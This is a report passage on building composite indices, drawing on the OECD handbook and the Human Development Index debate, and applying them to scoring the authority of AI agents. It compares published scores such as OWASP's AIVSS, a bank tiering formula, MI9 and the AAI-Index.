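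The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a widely used guide to such decisions. It sets out ten steps for building indices that compare countries. Four of them matter most for authority: stating what the index measures, putting the components on a common scale, weighting and combining them, and testing whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

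### Stating what the number measures

The OECD warns against adding inputs to outputs. An innovation index that combines research spending with the number of new products, for instance, measures neither effort nor success. An index of authority could have a similar problem, because its four components mix what an agent could do with what it did.

Suppose that a company accepts this mixture for now and wants to score three agents. A research reader looks things up in many databases and can rent computers to analyse what it finds. A coding agent changes software, and a payments agent pays suppliers. The company's records give the following figures, with scores from 0 to 1 in brackets:

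| Component | Research reader | Coding agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth (systems within reach) | 200 (1.0) | 100 (0.5) | 20 (0.1) |
| Resources the agent could commit before anyone could step in | $200,000 (0.2) | $500,000 (0.5) | $900,000 (0.9) |
| Irreversibility of its least reversible permitted action | 10% (0.1) | 50% (0.5) | 100% (1.0) |
| Unsupervised actions a day | 10,000 (1.0) | 100 (0.5) | 10 (0.2) |

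A real company may be missing some of these figures. The OECD points out that values are often missing for a reason. High-income households, for example, are less likely to report their incomes. Companies with the weakest controls may likewise be the least able to count unsupervised actions, so filling the gap with the average of the other agents would probably understate their number. A cautious assessor would use the upper bound, so if nobody knows how many of the coding agent's actions are unsupervised, the assessor would count all of them as unsupervised.

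### Putting the components on a common scale

Normalisation converts the raw figures into scores that can be combined. The assessor in this example divided the number of systems by 200 and the dollar amount by $1 million. Irreversibility needed no conversion because it was already a share. The assessor scored the number of unsupervised actions per day in bands, with 10 scoring 0.2, 100 scoring 0.5 and 10,000 scoring 1.0.

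Several common methods would make the index unsuitable for tracking change. An assessor could rank the agents on each component, calculate how many standard deviations each agent lies from the average, or divide each agent's value by the largest among the current agents. If every agent's spending limit doubled, none of these scores would change. With the last method, adding one agent with a limit of $9 million would also cut the payments agent's resource score from 1.0 to 0.1, although its authority had not changed.

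Fixed reference points solve this problem but create a smaller one, because all values above the maximum get the same score. The Human Development Index uses a fixed minimum and maximum for each component, and according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), income above $75,000 a person adds nothing to a country's score. Nine countries exceeded that ceiling in 2023. With a ceiling of $1 million, an agent whose limit rose from $1 million to $10 million would stay at 1.0, much as it would stay at the top autonomy level.

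An assessor could accommodate large values by taking logarithms, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the score. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) does this for income in its Human Development Index because it assumes that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The same reasoning does not seem to apply to authority over money. An agent that can lose $10 million can do ten times as much financial damage as one that can lose $1 million, but a logarithmic score would make the two look similar.

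### Weights as exchange rates

The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their arithmetic mean. This gives 0.575 for the research reader, 0.55 for the payments agent and 0.50 for the coding agent.

An assessor who takes a simple average is still choosing weights, because it weights every component equally. In an arithmetic mean, the weights determine how much of one component offsets a given amount of another. With equal weights here, ten percentage points of irreversibility count as much as $100,000 of resources or 20 more systems within reach. If the company doubles the weight on irreversibility, making the weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the same ten points count as much as $200,000. The payments agent then scores 0.64, the coding agent 0.50 and the reader 0.48, so a change that many managers would consider reasonable moves the reader from first to last.

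There is no neutral way to set the weights. A company could ask experts to divide 100 points among the components and average their answers, but the OECD cautions that experts may give more points to whatever they think most urgently needs attention than to what matters most. Statistical methods can set weights according to how the components vary together, but those weights only correct for overlap. In an OECD example that ranked 23 countries on technological achievement, South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with weights that experts set by comparing the indicators in pairs.

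Overlap between components can also cause double counting, because whatever they share receives both of their weights. If connecting an agent to a payment service raises both its breadth and its resource score by 0.2, the equally weighted arithmetic mean of the four components rises by 0.1, twice as much as if the assessor had recorded the change once.

Correlation alone does not prove double counting. The OECD describes an index of electronic business in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88, and asks whether the two measure the same thing. Breadth and resources will often rise together as companies come to trust their agents, and both may be real increases in authority.

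### How far one component can make up for another

The research reader ranks first in the equally weighted arithmetic mean because its high scores for breadth and unsupervised action offset its low score for potential harm. Compensability is the degree to which an index lets high scores on some components offset low scores on others. The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory because a loss of 0.1 on one component always cancels a gain of 0.1 on another with the same weight, whether the scores are high or low.

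A geometric mean allows less compensation. With four components, it is the fourth root of their product:

Score = (breadth × resources × irreversibility × unsupervised action)^(1/4)

The research reader's geometric mean is (1.0 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 1.0)^(1/4), or about 0.38. The payments agent scores about 0.37 and the coding agent 0.50, so the coding agent moves from last to first although none of the data changed.

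The geometric mean responds to proportional changes. Doubling the payments agent's breadth from 0.1 to 0.2 raises its score by 19 per cent, while raising its resources by the same 0.1, from 0.9 to 1.0, adds less than 3 per cent. An agent with even component scores therefore gets a higher combined score than one with the same arithmetic mean but uneven scores.

### The Human Development Index as a precedent

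For twenty years, UNDP calculated the Human Development Index as the arithmetic mean of each country's scores for health, education and income. In 2010 it switched to a geometric mean, which Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010) had proposed in *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, a research paper for UNDP. The UN's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* explains that one of the most serious criticisms of the old formula was that it allowed perfect substitution between the components, so a high score in one could fully offset a low score in another. China's three scores were 0.847, 0.589 and 0.584, which gave it an index of 0.663 under the new formula, compared with 0.673 under an arithmetic mean. Countries with more uneven scores lost more, but the effect on the rankings was moderate.

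Rodríguez, who was UNDP's head of research on the report, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than it did before, but under the old formula the value of better health did not depend on how bad health was.

*The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute, criticised the new formula for making Africa look worse. Rodríguez replied that the formula lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average only from 64.1 to 62.3 per cent of the world's, and that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like the results.

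A more serious objection concerned the trade-offs the formula implies between components. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, calculated that the national income per person needed to offset one extra year of life expectancy was $0.51 in Zimbabwe and $8,800 in Qatar. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the minimum that its income score was nearly zero, and because the formula multiplies the component scores, the other components had almost no effect on the total. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, adds that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to reach the score of the next-lowest country.

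Rodríguez answered that the index measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to live in ways they find worthwhile, not how much a society values each component. Extra income adds very little to capabilities in a rich country, so a huge ratio between Qatar and Zimbabwe is unsurprising. Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw, but pointed out that anyone who cares how far components can substitute for one another already cares about their exchange rates. Other formulas also limit substitution, and one of them gave Zimbabwe a score of 0.45 instead of 0.14.

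UNDP has kept the geometric mean for the three main components of the Human Development Index. But within education it now takes the arithmetic mean of adults' years of schooling and the years children can expect, because it accepts that one can fully make up for the other. An index of authority could also mix the two methods, for example by adding up the systems an agent can reach to get its breadth, then multiplying the result by the other components.

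The geometric mean used in the Human Development Index is less suitable for an index of authority. UNDP chose it to expose weak spots, so a country that neglects one component gets a lower score. That works when a high score is good, but in an index of authority a high score is a warning, and the same formula would hide a dangerous concentration of authority. It lowers the payments agent's score because the agent has few systems within reach, even though the agent can irreversibly send $900,000.

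An assessor could reverse this effect by subtracting each component from 1, taking the geometric mean of the results, and subtracting that mean from 1. The payments agent would then score 1.0 because its actions are completely irreversible, but the research reader would also score 1.0 because of its breadth. This version is therefore too sensitive to any single component that reaches its maximum.

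### Zeros and changes of unit

A geometric mean is zero whenever any component is zero. This is right for an agent that can't reach any systems, since it has no authority, but it can also give zero to an agent with a lot of authority. For example, an agent that has no budget but can irreversibly delete files on all 200 systems without supervision has scores of 1.0, 0, 1.0 and 1.0. Their arithmetic mean is 0.75, but their geometric mean is 0.

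The usual remedy is to replace zeros with a small number. For its index of gender inequality, UNDP recorded countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1 per cent, reasoning that women there still had some political influence. The choice of number can change the ranking. The deleting agent scores 0.56, the highest of the four agents, if the assessor replaces its zero with 0.1, but 0.32, the lowest, if the assessor uses 0.01.

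The main mathematical advantage of the geometric mean appears when the units change. Suppose the company measures resources in millions of Canadian dollars, at 1.4 to the US dollar, without rescaling the result. The three resource scores become 0.28, 0.7 and 1.26.

| Agent | Arithmetic mean, US dollars | Arithmetic mean, Canadian dollars | Geometric mean, US dollars | Geometric mean, Canadian dollars |
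|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reader | 0.575 | 0.595 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Coding agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Payments agent | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

With the arithmetic mean, the conversion moves the payments agent above the reader agent because it adds more to the payments agent's score. With the geometric mean, the conversion multiplies every agent's score by the same number, 1.4^(1/4), so the order cannot change.

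Dividing by a fixed maximum of $1 million gives the same result in any currency, but the choice of maximum is in effect another weight in an arithmetic mean. If the maximum had been C$1 million, or about $714,000, the arithmetic ranking would have changed just as it did here.

The guarantee holds only when a ratio scale, which has a true zero, is multiplied by a constant. In an OECD example, a country's combined score for temperature and humidity rises slightly from one year to the next if temperature is measured in Celsius but falls slightly if it is measured in Fahrenheit, because neither scale starts at a true zero. Subtracting a minimum can also change the result. If the assessor counted only resources above $100,000 and kept the ceiling at $1 million, the payments agent would score 0.37 in the geometric mean and the reader 0.32. The bands for unsupervised action aren't a ratio scale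 either, since a score of 1.0 stands for 100 times as many actions as a score of 0.5, rather than twice as many. Redrawing the bands could therefore change either ranking.

### Testing whether the ranking is robust

An index is robust if reasonable changes in the method don't change its main results. The OECD recommends varying many choices at once, such as which components to include, and publishing the range of results. Just a few variations show that the three-agent example is not robust.

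| Method | Research reader | Coding agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic mean, double weight on irreversibility | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Geometric mean, double weight on irreversibility | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean of distances below 1, equal weights | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

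Each agent ranks first, or ties for first, under at least one method. If the company's board reviewed every agent scoring above 0.52, it would review the reader and the payments agent under the first method and no agents under the third.

The OECD also describes a method that allows no compensation. The method compares agents two at a time and adds up the weights of the components on which each scores higher, ignoring the size of the difference. With equal weights, every pair in this example ties two to two, so the method produces no ranking. With double weight on irreversibility, the payments agent ranks first, the coding agent second and the reader third.

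These agents have unusually different profiles, and an index is more stable when its components rise and fall together. But real indices can be unstable too. South Korea fell from fifth to sixteenth in a ranking of technological achievement when the OECD used a geometric mean.

Where money or a duty depends on a composite score, the relevant test of different weights is how many decisions they would change. Ravallion shows that a high correlation between two versions of an index, which makers of indices often cite as a defence, isn't enough. The World Bank has used an index of countries' policies to help allocate cheap loans, with extra weight on governance. This version has a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted one, yet Ravallion estimated that the extra weight changed the allocations of 31 of the 77 eligible countries by at least 20 per cent.

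### A score in dollars a day

Ravallion contrasts two kinds of composite index. Gross domestic product adds up very different goods, but it weights them by their prices, and economists have a theory of what those prices mean. In a "mashup" index, the maker chooses the components and weights, guided by little except what data exist. All the scores so far for the three agents are mashups.

An assessor can avoid choosing weights by multiplying quantities whose product already means something:

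Daily figure = actions per day × unsupervised share × value affected per action × unrecoverable share

The result, in dollars per day, is the value that would be permanently lost if every unsupervised action on an ordinary day were wrong.

| Agent | Actions per day | Unsupervised share | Value affected per action | Unrecoverable share | Daily figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reader | 10,000 | 100% | $1 | 1% | $100 |
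| Coding agent | 200 | 50% | $2,000 | 5% | $10,000 |
| Payments agent | 50 | 20% | $5,000 | 100% | $50,000 |

The unrecoverable shares for the reader and the coding agent are lower than their irreversibility scores because the shares describe the average action, while the scores are based on the least reversible action each agent may take. The daily figure leaves out the error rate, so it measures authority rather than expected losses and doesn't fall merely because the model becomes more accurate. If one in a thousand of the payments agent's unsupervised payments is wrong, for example, the expected loss is $50 a day.

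The payments agent's figure is 500 times the reader's, whereas the equally weighted arithmetic mean put the reader slightly ahead. Anyone can check what this difference means, and the same is true of changes over time. If the payments agent's figure doubles, the company can see whether the agent made more payments, made larger ones or had less supervision. Zeros no longer need special treatment. If a person properly reviews every action, no unsupervised value is at stake, so the figure should be zero.

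Multiplying averages can mislead when the factors are related. If the company holds large payments for approval, and the ten unsupervised payments a day therefore average only $200, the true figure is $2,000 a day, not $50,000. The assessor should therefore multiply value by unrecoverable share for each unsupervised action, or for each class of similar actions, and then add the results.

The value affected is the hardest part to estimate. A payment has an obvious value, but the $2,000 assigned to a code change is a guess at what the changed software is worth. If the true value were $10,000, the coding agent would equal the payments agent. The reader agent would overtake the payments agent only if someone had misjudged a factor more than 500-fold. The company can be confident that the reader agent belongs at the bottom, but less confident about the order of the other two.

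Ravallion argues that there is nothing wrong with a money measure if it includes the right things at the right prices. But some effects of an agent's actions, such as the disclosure of medical records, have no acceptable price, so the company would have to report the number of sensitive records separately.

### The worst case

The formula for the daily figure does not include breadth of access. If the research reader gains access to 200 more databases but still makes 10,000 look-ups of the same kind a day, its figure stays at $100. A system that an agent can reach but does not use has no effect on the agent's ordinary actions, but it matters when something unusual happens, such as an attacker taking over the agent or the agent mistaking a live database for a test one.

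A second figure can cover this possibility. It extends the calculation used for spending limits to everything the agent can reach:

Worst-case figure = the smaller of (total value within reach) and (hard limit per day × days until someone can step in)

The total value includes the money and computing power the agent can commit, and the cost of rebuilding anything it can destroy. This brings breadth back into the calculation, because each additional system can add to the total. If the coding agent's software is backed up, only its cloud computing account is at risk.

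| Agent | Total value within reach | Hard limit per day | Days until someone can step in | Worst-case figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reader | $200,000 | None | 7 | $200,000 |
| Coding agent | $500,000 | None | 1 | $500,000 |
| Payments agent | $2 million | $300,000 | 3 | $900,000 |

A decision can change one figure without changing the other. If the company has someone check the payments account every day, the worst case falls from $900,000 to $300,000, while the daily figure stays at $50,000. If an administrator gives the coding agent a login to a customer database that has no backup and would cost $3 million to rebuild, the worst case rises to $3.5 million, while the daily figure stays at $10,000 as long as the agent does not use the database.

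When there is no hard limit, quick intervention may not help, because the agent could destroy everything within reach in a few seconds. The assessor can also multiply the worst case by the share of the loss that could not be recovered, which should be taken from the agent's worst action rather than its average one. For the coding agent, that share is 50 per cent for the worst action and 5 per cent for an average one, so its adjusted worst case is $250,000, not $25,000.

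Keeping the figures apart also resolves the confusion between inputs and outputs. The daily figure measures the authority an agent exercises, while the worst-case figure measures the authority it could exercise. The worst-case figure is closer to what an index of exercisable authority should score, and a company can calculate it for a new agent that has not yet acted. Its main gap is that it doesn't capture disclosure. If some of the research reader's databases are confidential, an attacker could copy all of them without raising the worst-case dollar figure, so the index needs a separate count of sensitive records here too.

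### One number or a profile

Two dollar figures and a count of sensitive records already form a small profile of the company. Many critics of composite indices would combine the components no further than this, or even less. Ravallion doubts that a mashup index adds much to a "dashboard" that shows each component separately. Policies act on components, so a government that wants to improve its overall score has to look at the components separately first. The total may also hide a serious failing that is visible in one component.

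Supporters of a single number argue that people ignore dashboards. Alkire, in *Measures of Human Development*, notes that institutions create international indices to attract policymakers' attention, expose poor performance and encourage improvement. Zoundi, who works for UNDP, gives examples of governments using the Human Development Index. Brazil has calculated it for individual municipalities to help direct social policy, and Brunei aims to be among the top ten countries by 2035. A company board that would never read four figures for each of two thousand agents might well ask why one total had doubled.

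Attention can do harm, however, if people respond by improving the score instead of what it stands for. Ravallion recounts that the president of a developing country told a minister to do something quickly about its low rank in the World Bank's ease of doing business index. The minister picked a few indicators that simple legislation could change, and the rank improved markedly, but the minister admitted that the country's development would probably not benefit. A company could game the arithmetic mean in a similar way. Removing 100 harmless public databases from the research reader would cut its score from 0.575 to 0.45, but would leave both dollar figures unchanged. The dollar figures could still be gamed in other ways, such as by assigning a low value to each action.

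A decision tree is an alternative to both scores and dashboards. Computer security teams commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and OWASP, a software security foundation, has extended this kind of scoring to AI agents. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected that CVSS does arithmetic on ordered ratings without justifying its formula. They proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree. An organisation answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and how exposed the affected system is. The answers determine how urgently to act, from leaving the flaw for now to fixing it immediately.

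A company could build a similar tree for its agents. The first question might be whether the agent can take any action that is more than 25% irreversible. The research reader can't, so it would need only routine logging. The second might be whether the agent's worst-case figure exceeds $750,000. The coding agent's doesn't, so a manager could approve it, but the payments agent's does, so it would go to the board. The company doesn't have to decide how many dollars equal ten points of irreversibility, and anyone can see why the payments agent needs more scrutiny.

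Defenders of scores can reply that the tree only moves the judgements into its cut-offs. Someone had to choose a quarter and $750,000, and a worst case of $751,000 gets a very different answer from one of $749,000. A tree also tracks growth poorly. If the payments agent's worst case rose from $900,000 to $9 million, the answer would still be to ask the board, and the agent's autonomy level would also stay the same.

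The choice depends partly on the purpose. The tree is better than any of the means for deciding what to do about one agent, because it leads directly to an action and the reasons for that action are visible. Following a trend requires a quantity that can keep rising, and the dollar figures provide one without arbitrary weights. There is little reason to merge the two dollar figures into a single score. The payments agent's $50,000 is an amount per day and its $900,000 is the size of a single disaster, so adding them would require another exchange rate, between ordinary business and catastrophe.

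## Scores already proposed for AI agents

Security specialists, banks and researchers have published several formulas for scoring AI agents. A company could adopt one instead of building its own index, but the score would have to rise when an agent gains authority and fall when it loses some. Most of the published scores don't do this because they measure something else, such as the severity of a software flaw or the sophistication of an agent's design.

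### Flaws in agents

The most detailed score is OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* by Ken Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders.

AIVSS scores one flaw at a time. The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10, and raises it according to the kind of agent that has the flaw. OWASP's reasoning is that a flaw exposing a database does more harm in an agent that can also email the data to a competitor than in a program that only produces reports. The assessor grades the agent on ten factors:

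| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always involved | Acts alone only in test or non-critical settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud services |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain language for questions, not actions | Plain-language prompts drive actions |
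| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation | Wide variation with weak limits |
| Opacity | Complete records | Partial records | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on different roles as it runs |
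| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, control flow or code |

The ten grades add up to the factor sum, and the score is:

AIVSS = (base + (10 − base) × factor sum/10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The base is the flaw's CVSS score, and the factors add part of the difference between that score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack or a detailed description of one exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP's defaults are 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1 for the mitigation factor. In one of its examples, a flaw has a base of 2.1 and the agent's factor sum is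 6.5. The result is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 7.1, which moves the flaw from the "low" severity band to "high".

### Why AIVSS does not measure authority

With the default settings, going from none of the factors to all ten adds about 7.7 points to a flaw with a base score of 2.1, but only about 0.6 to one with a base score of 9.4. The same agent can have both flaws, so this difference can't reflect its authority. If the agent has all ten factors in full, every flaw in it scores at least 9.7, so further authority can hardly raise the score.

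OWASP's ten worked examples show the same pattern. Their base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but seven of the final scores are rated "critical" and the other three "high". The largest increase, 5.0 points, is for an assistant graded 0 for tools. An agent with full grades for both tools and autonomy gains only 0.5 points, because its base score is already 9.4.

The factors also omit most of what an index of authority needs. The tools factor covers breadth of access in three grades, and the autonomy factor covers whether the agent acts without approval, but not how often it does so. No factor covers the resources an agent controls, whether its actions can be reversed, or the rate at which it acts. If a company raised its payments agent's daily limit from $300,000 to $3 million, all ten grades would stay the same.

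Breadth of access can also affect the base, because OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent could reach. Wider access may therefore raise both the base and the tools grade, but a higher base leaves less room for the factors to raise the score.

The tools grade can have little effect on the score, as the GitHub assistant shows. Suppose an assessor grades the assistant's tools 1 with the broad access token and 0 with the narrow, read-only one, and the base stays the same. Replacing the broad token with the narrow one removes 94 per cent of the assistant's granted authority, but lowers the score by only 0.8 if the flaw's base is 2.1, and by 0.06 if it is 9.4. Deleting the assistant's long-term memory would lower the score by the same amount.

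Safeguards have a much larger effect. The mitigation factor multiplies the whole result, so it can push the score below the CVSS score, which OWASP calls a floor for the risk. With strong safeguards, no flaw can score above 6.7, which is in the "medium" band, even if the agent can do irreversible damage across a company. Human approval could count twice, since it lowers the autonomy grade and may qualify as a safeguard.

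AIVSS is meant for deciding which flaws to deal with first, and most of these weaknesses matter less for that purpose. A flaw that scores 9.4 is urgent in any agent, so it makes little difference that the factors add only half a point. When the factors instead account for most of a score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because repairing the flaw alone will do little to reduce the risk.

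OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores. The scores rank flaws, but the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP also says assessors should treat scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal. A company that follows this guidance can't average scores across its agents and should ignore a rise from 9.1 to 9.9.

The formula adds the ten grades, so keeping memory across sessions counts as much as acting alone in live systems. OWASP suggests that a committee use the scores, together with its own judgement, to class each agent as high, moderate or low risk, but gives no rule for combining the scores of several flaws into one class. The project is also developing a version of SSVC, the decision-tree method, for agents.

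### A score for banks' inventories

Banks keep inventories of the statistical models they use, such as credit-scoring models, and assign each one to a tier that reflects how much harm it could do. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for placing AI agents in these tiers. It applies to a whole agent instead of a single flaw, which brings it closer to a measure of authority:

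R = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools

One proposed score rates an agent's impact from 1, if it only looks things up, to 10, if it can change a trading or credit system without human confirmation. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones, but tools can add no more than 20 in total. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

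This score separates the reminder agent from the trading agent, which the scale based on user roles put at the same autonomy level. Suppose an assessor gives the reminder agent an impact of 2 and the trading agent an impact of 10. Both have an autonomy of 5 and one irreversible tool. The reminder agent scores 8 (Tier 3) and the trading agent scores 32 (Tier 1). But the trading agent would still score 32 if its limit rose from $1 million to $10 million, because its impact is already at the maximum. The number of orders it places doesn't affect its score either.

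The limit on the tools term keeps a large number of low-risk tools from inflating an agent's score, which can also happen with plain counts of tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. If the formula added the tools' weights to the product of impact and autonomy, this agent would score 32. With the limit and the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3. However, four irreversible tools, such as wire transfers, reach the maximum of 20, and so do 40 tools for looking up internal data, so both sets add the same amount to the score.

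Narayanan and Nagaraj show that the tools term adds at most 8 points, which isn't enough to lift an agent from zero to Tier 2. This doesn't prove, as they say it does, that the breadth of an agent's tools can never raise its tier by itself. For example, an agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 has 12.6 points without any tools. Fourteen tools for reading internal data would bring it to 15.4 and move it from Tier 3 to Tier 2. Seven of the 17 invented agents in their inventory would drop a tier without their tools, although some of those tools may well justify the higher tier.

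The score also counts the lack of supervision twice. An impact grade of 10 requires that no person confirms the agent's actions, and the autonomy grade also reflects this. An index could avoid the double counting by measuring supervision in a separate component and grading impact as if the agent were unsupervised.

### Agency and capability

Two other scores depend mainly on how sophisticated an agent is. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) describe a system they developed at the bank Barclays to oversee agents while they run. Its Agency-Risk Index determines how closely to monitor each agent. An assessor scores the agent from 0 to 3 on 12 criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much an agent retains from one session to the next). The index is the total divided by the maximum of 36, and it is split into four tiers at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

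Only one of the 12 criteria, decision authority, directly concerns supervision. If a company that required approval for every action instead lets the agent make all its own decisions, the index rises by 3/36, or about 0.08. Giving the agent a memory that lasts across sessions could raise all four continuity criteria from 0 to 2, which would add 8/36, or about 0.22, almost three times as much.

An agent that can only empty a bank account, without needing approval, would score about 0.08 and fall in the lowest tier. The "resource orchestration" criterion would not correct this, because it measures how well the agent coordinates its tools rather than how much money it controls.

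Wang and colleagues consider money and reversibility in a separate table, used to decide how strongly to restrict an agent that breaks a rule. The table has three grades of financial exposure, with boundaries at $10,000 and $100,000, and three grades of recovery, from "easily reversible" to permanent. These facts depend on the deployment, so recording them separately from the agent's design is reasonable. However, this means an agent connected to a test account has the same index score as an identical one connected to a company's main account.

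The AAI-Index measures capability, so it is further from a measure of authority. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) introduces it to track progress from simple automation to artificial general intelligence and beyond. The index has ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination with other agents, physical action, accuracy of beliefs and economic throughput. An agent is scored from 0 to 1 on each axis based on its results on a set of test tasks, and the index is the weighted geometric mean of these scores.

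Because Chojecki's index is a geometric mean, a zero on any component makes the whole index zero. Systems at the two lowest levels of the scale have a self-revision score of zero by definition, so they all have an index of zero. An agent that could not improve itself would therefore score zero even if it could pay out a company's entire cash reserve.

Two of the axes look similar to components of authority. Autonomy depends on how many actions the agent takes without interruption, up to a limit, but it describes behaviour in a test, not how people supervise the agent at work. Economic throughput is the number of tasks an agent completes per hour, at a required quality, divided by its cost per hour, which simplifies to tasks per dollar. An agent that works twice as fast and costs twice as much per hour therefore gets the same throughput score, although it may take twice as many unsupervised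 actions a day.

### Adding up permitted actions

The Delegation Risk Framework proposes the only one of these scores designed to measure authority itself. Its authority scope is the sum of the impacts of all the actions an agent has permission to take:

Authority scope = sum of impact(a) over every permitted action a

The framework's page on authority lists no author and includes no test of the formula, so the only support for the formula is the reasoning behind it.

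The formula gives sensible results for the GitHub assistant. Suppose using a reading tool on one repository has an impact of 1 and using a writing tool has an impact of 5. With the broad token, the assistant can use 24 reading tools and 16 writing tools on ten repositories, so its authority scope is 240 + 800 = 1,040. With the narrow token, it is 24. The score falls by 98 per cent when the programmer replaces the broad token with the narrow one, and doesn't change when the assistant switches tasks.

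Authority scope measures granted authority, so it counts actions that would fail. Three of the repositories are archived, and excluding the write tools that don't work there lowers the score from 1,040 to 800. The lower figure measures exercisable authority.

A more serious problem is that a sum treats the actions as independent. Suppose a purchasing agent can spend the $20,000 in an account either by card or by bank transfer. Each action could use the whole balance, so the sum is $40,000, but the agent can spend the money only once. Conversely, the sum is too low when actions are more dangerous together than separately. Reading private code may do little harm, and so may posting a public comment, but an agent that can do both can publish the code.

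The framework doesn't define a unit for impact or what counts as one action. An email tool could count as one action or as one action per possible recipient. If the assessor measured impact in dollars and counted shared money only once, the result would be close to the total value within an agent's reach, which is part of the worst-case figure. It would still omit the hard spending limit and the time until someone can step in.

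### Evidence from incidents and raters

Researchers could test whether a score is reliable by scoring a group of agents and later comparing the scores with actual incidents, or by having several people score the same agents independently and measuring how often they agree.

Comparisons between an authority score and incident records should focus on the size of losses more than their number, because a careless agent with little authority may cause many small incidents while a well-behaved one with broad authority goes years without any. Still, a small loss doesn't show that an agent had little authority, since someone may have stopped it early.

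OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real security incidents for the 2026 edition of its list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The list ranks types of risk and doesn't score individual agents, so it doesn't test AIVSS.

The evidence OWASP presents for AIVSS itself is much weaker. In December 2025 it ran a survey that ranked ten types of risk by severity, and it describes the results as an "external validation signal". But the respondents were contributors to the project, and they didn't score any agents. Their ranking also fits the worked examples poorly. They placed manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks, but the example of it has the lowest score of the ten, at 7.1. This mismatch doesn't refute the formula, because each example covers only one case, but the survey doesn't support the formula either.

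OWASP also notes that the contributors' average ratings for the ten risks were close together and takes this as support for combining many factors. But averages can also be close because raters disagree and their differences cancel out. OWASP describes the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments.

Disagreement between raters could easily change decisions based on AIVSS. In the example that scores 7.1, OWASP gives the agent a full grade for self-modification because it updates its own goals. The scoring guide reserves that grade for agents that can change their tools, control flow or code, so another assessor might reasonably give 0.5. That would lower the score to 6.7 and the flaw's severity from "high" to "medium".

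The score from Narayanan and Nagaraj is similarly sensitive. One of their Tier 1 agents, which prepares reports on a bank's capital, scores 29.0 with an impact score of 10. If a second assessor gave it an impact score of 9, its total would fall to 26.6 and it would drop to Tier 2. They require a senior risk officer to countersign each impact score, which may catch careless grading but doesn't show whether two officers would agree. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement when they graded agents from the agents' code, and agreement was lowest on what the agents could do.

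The other tests in these works concern different questions. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated the failure of one of their 17 agents to see which others it would affect. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 scenarios generated by a language model, and it detected 99.8 per cent of the violations. This result is evidence of how well MI9 monitors agents, but it doesn't show whether agents with a higher Agency-Risk Index can do more damage. Wang and colleagues say MI9 still needs testing in live systems.

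Chojecki uses synthetic experiments to illustrate how current systems would fit on the AAI scale. AAI scores come from test results, so agreement between raters matters less for this index. Chojecki recommends reporting the scores' statistical uncertainty. Someone still has to choose the tasks and the reference points for 0 and 1, and those choices could change the ranking.

### Which components the scores cover

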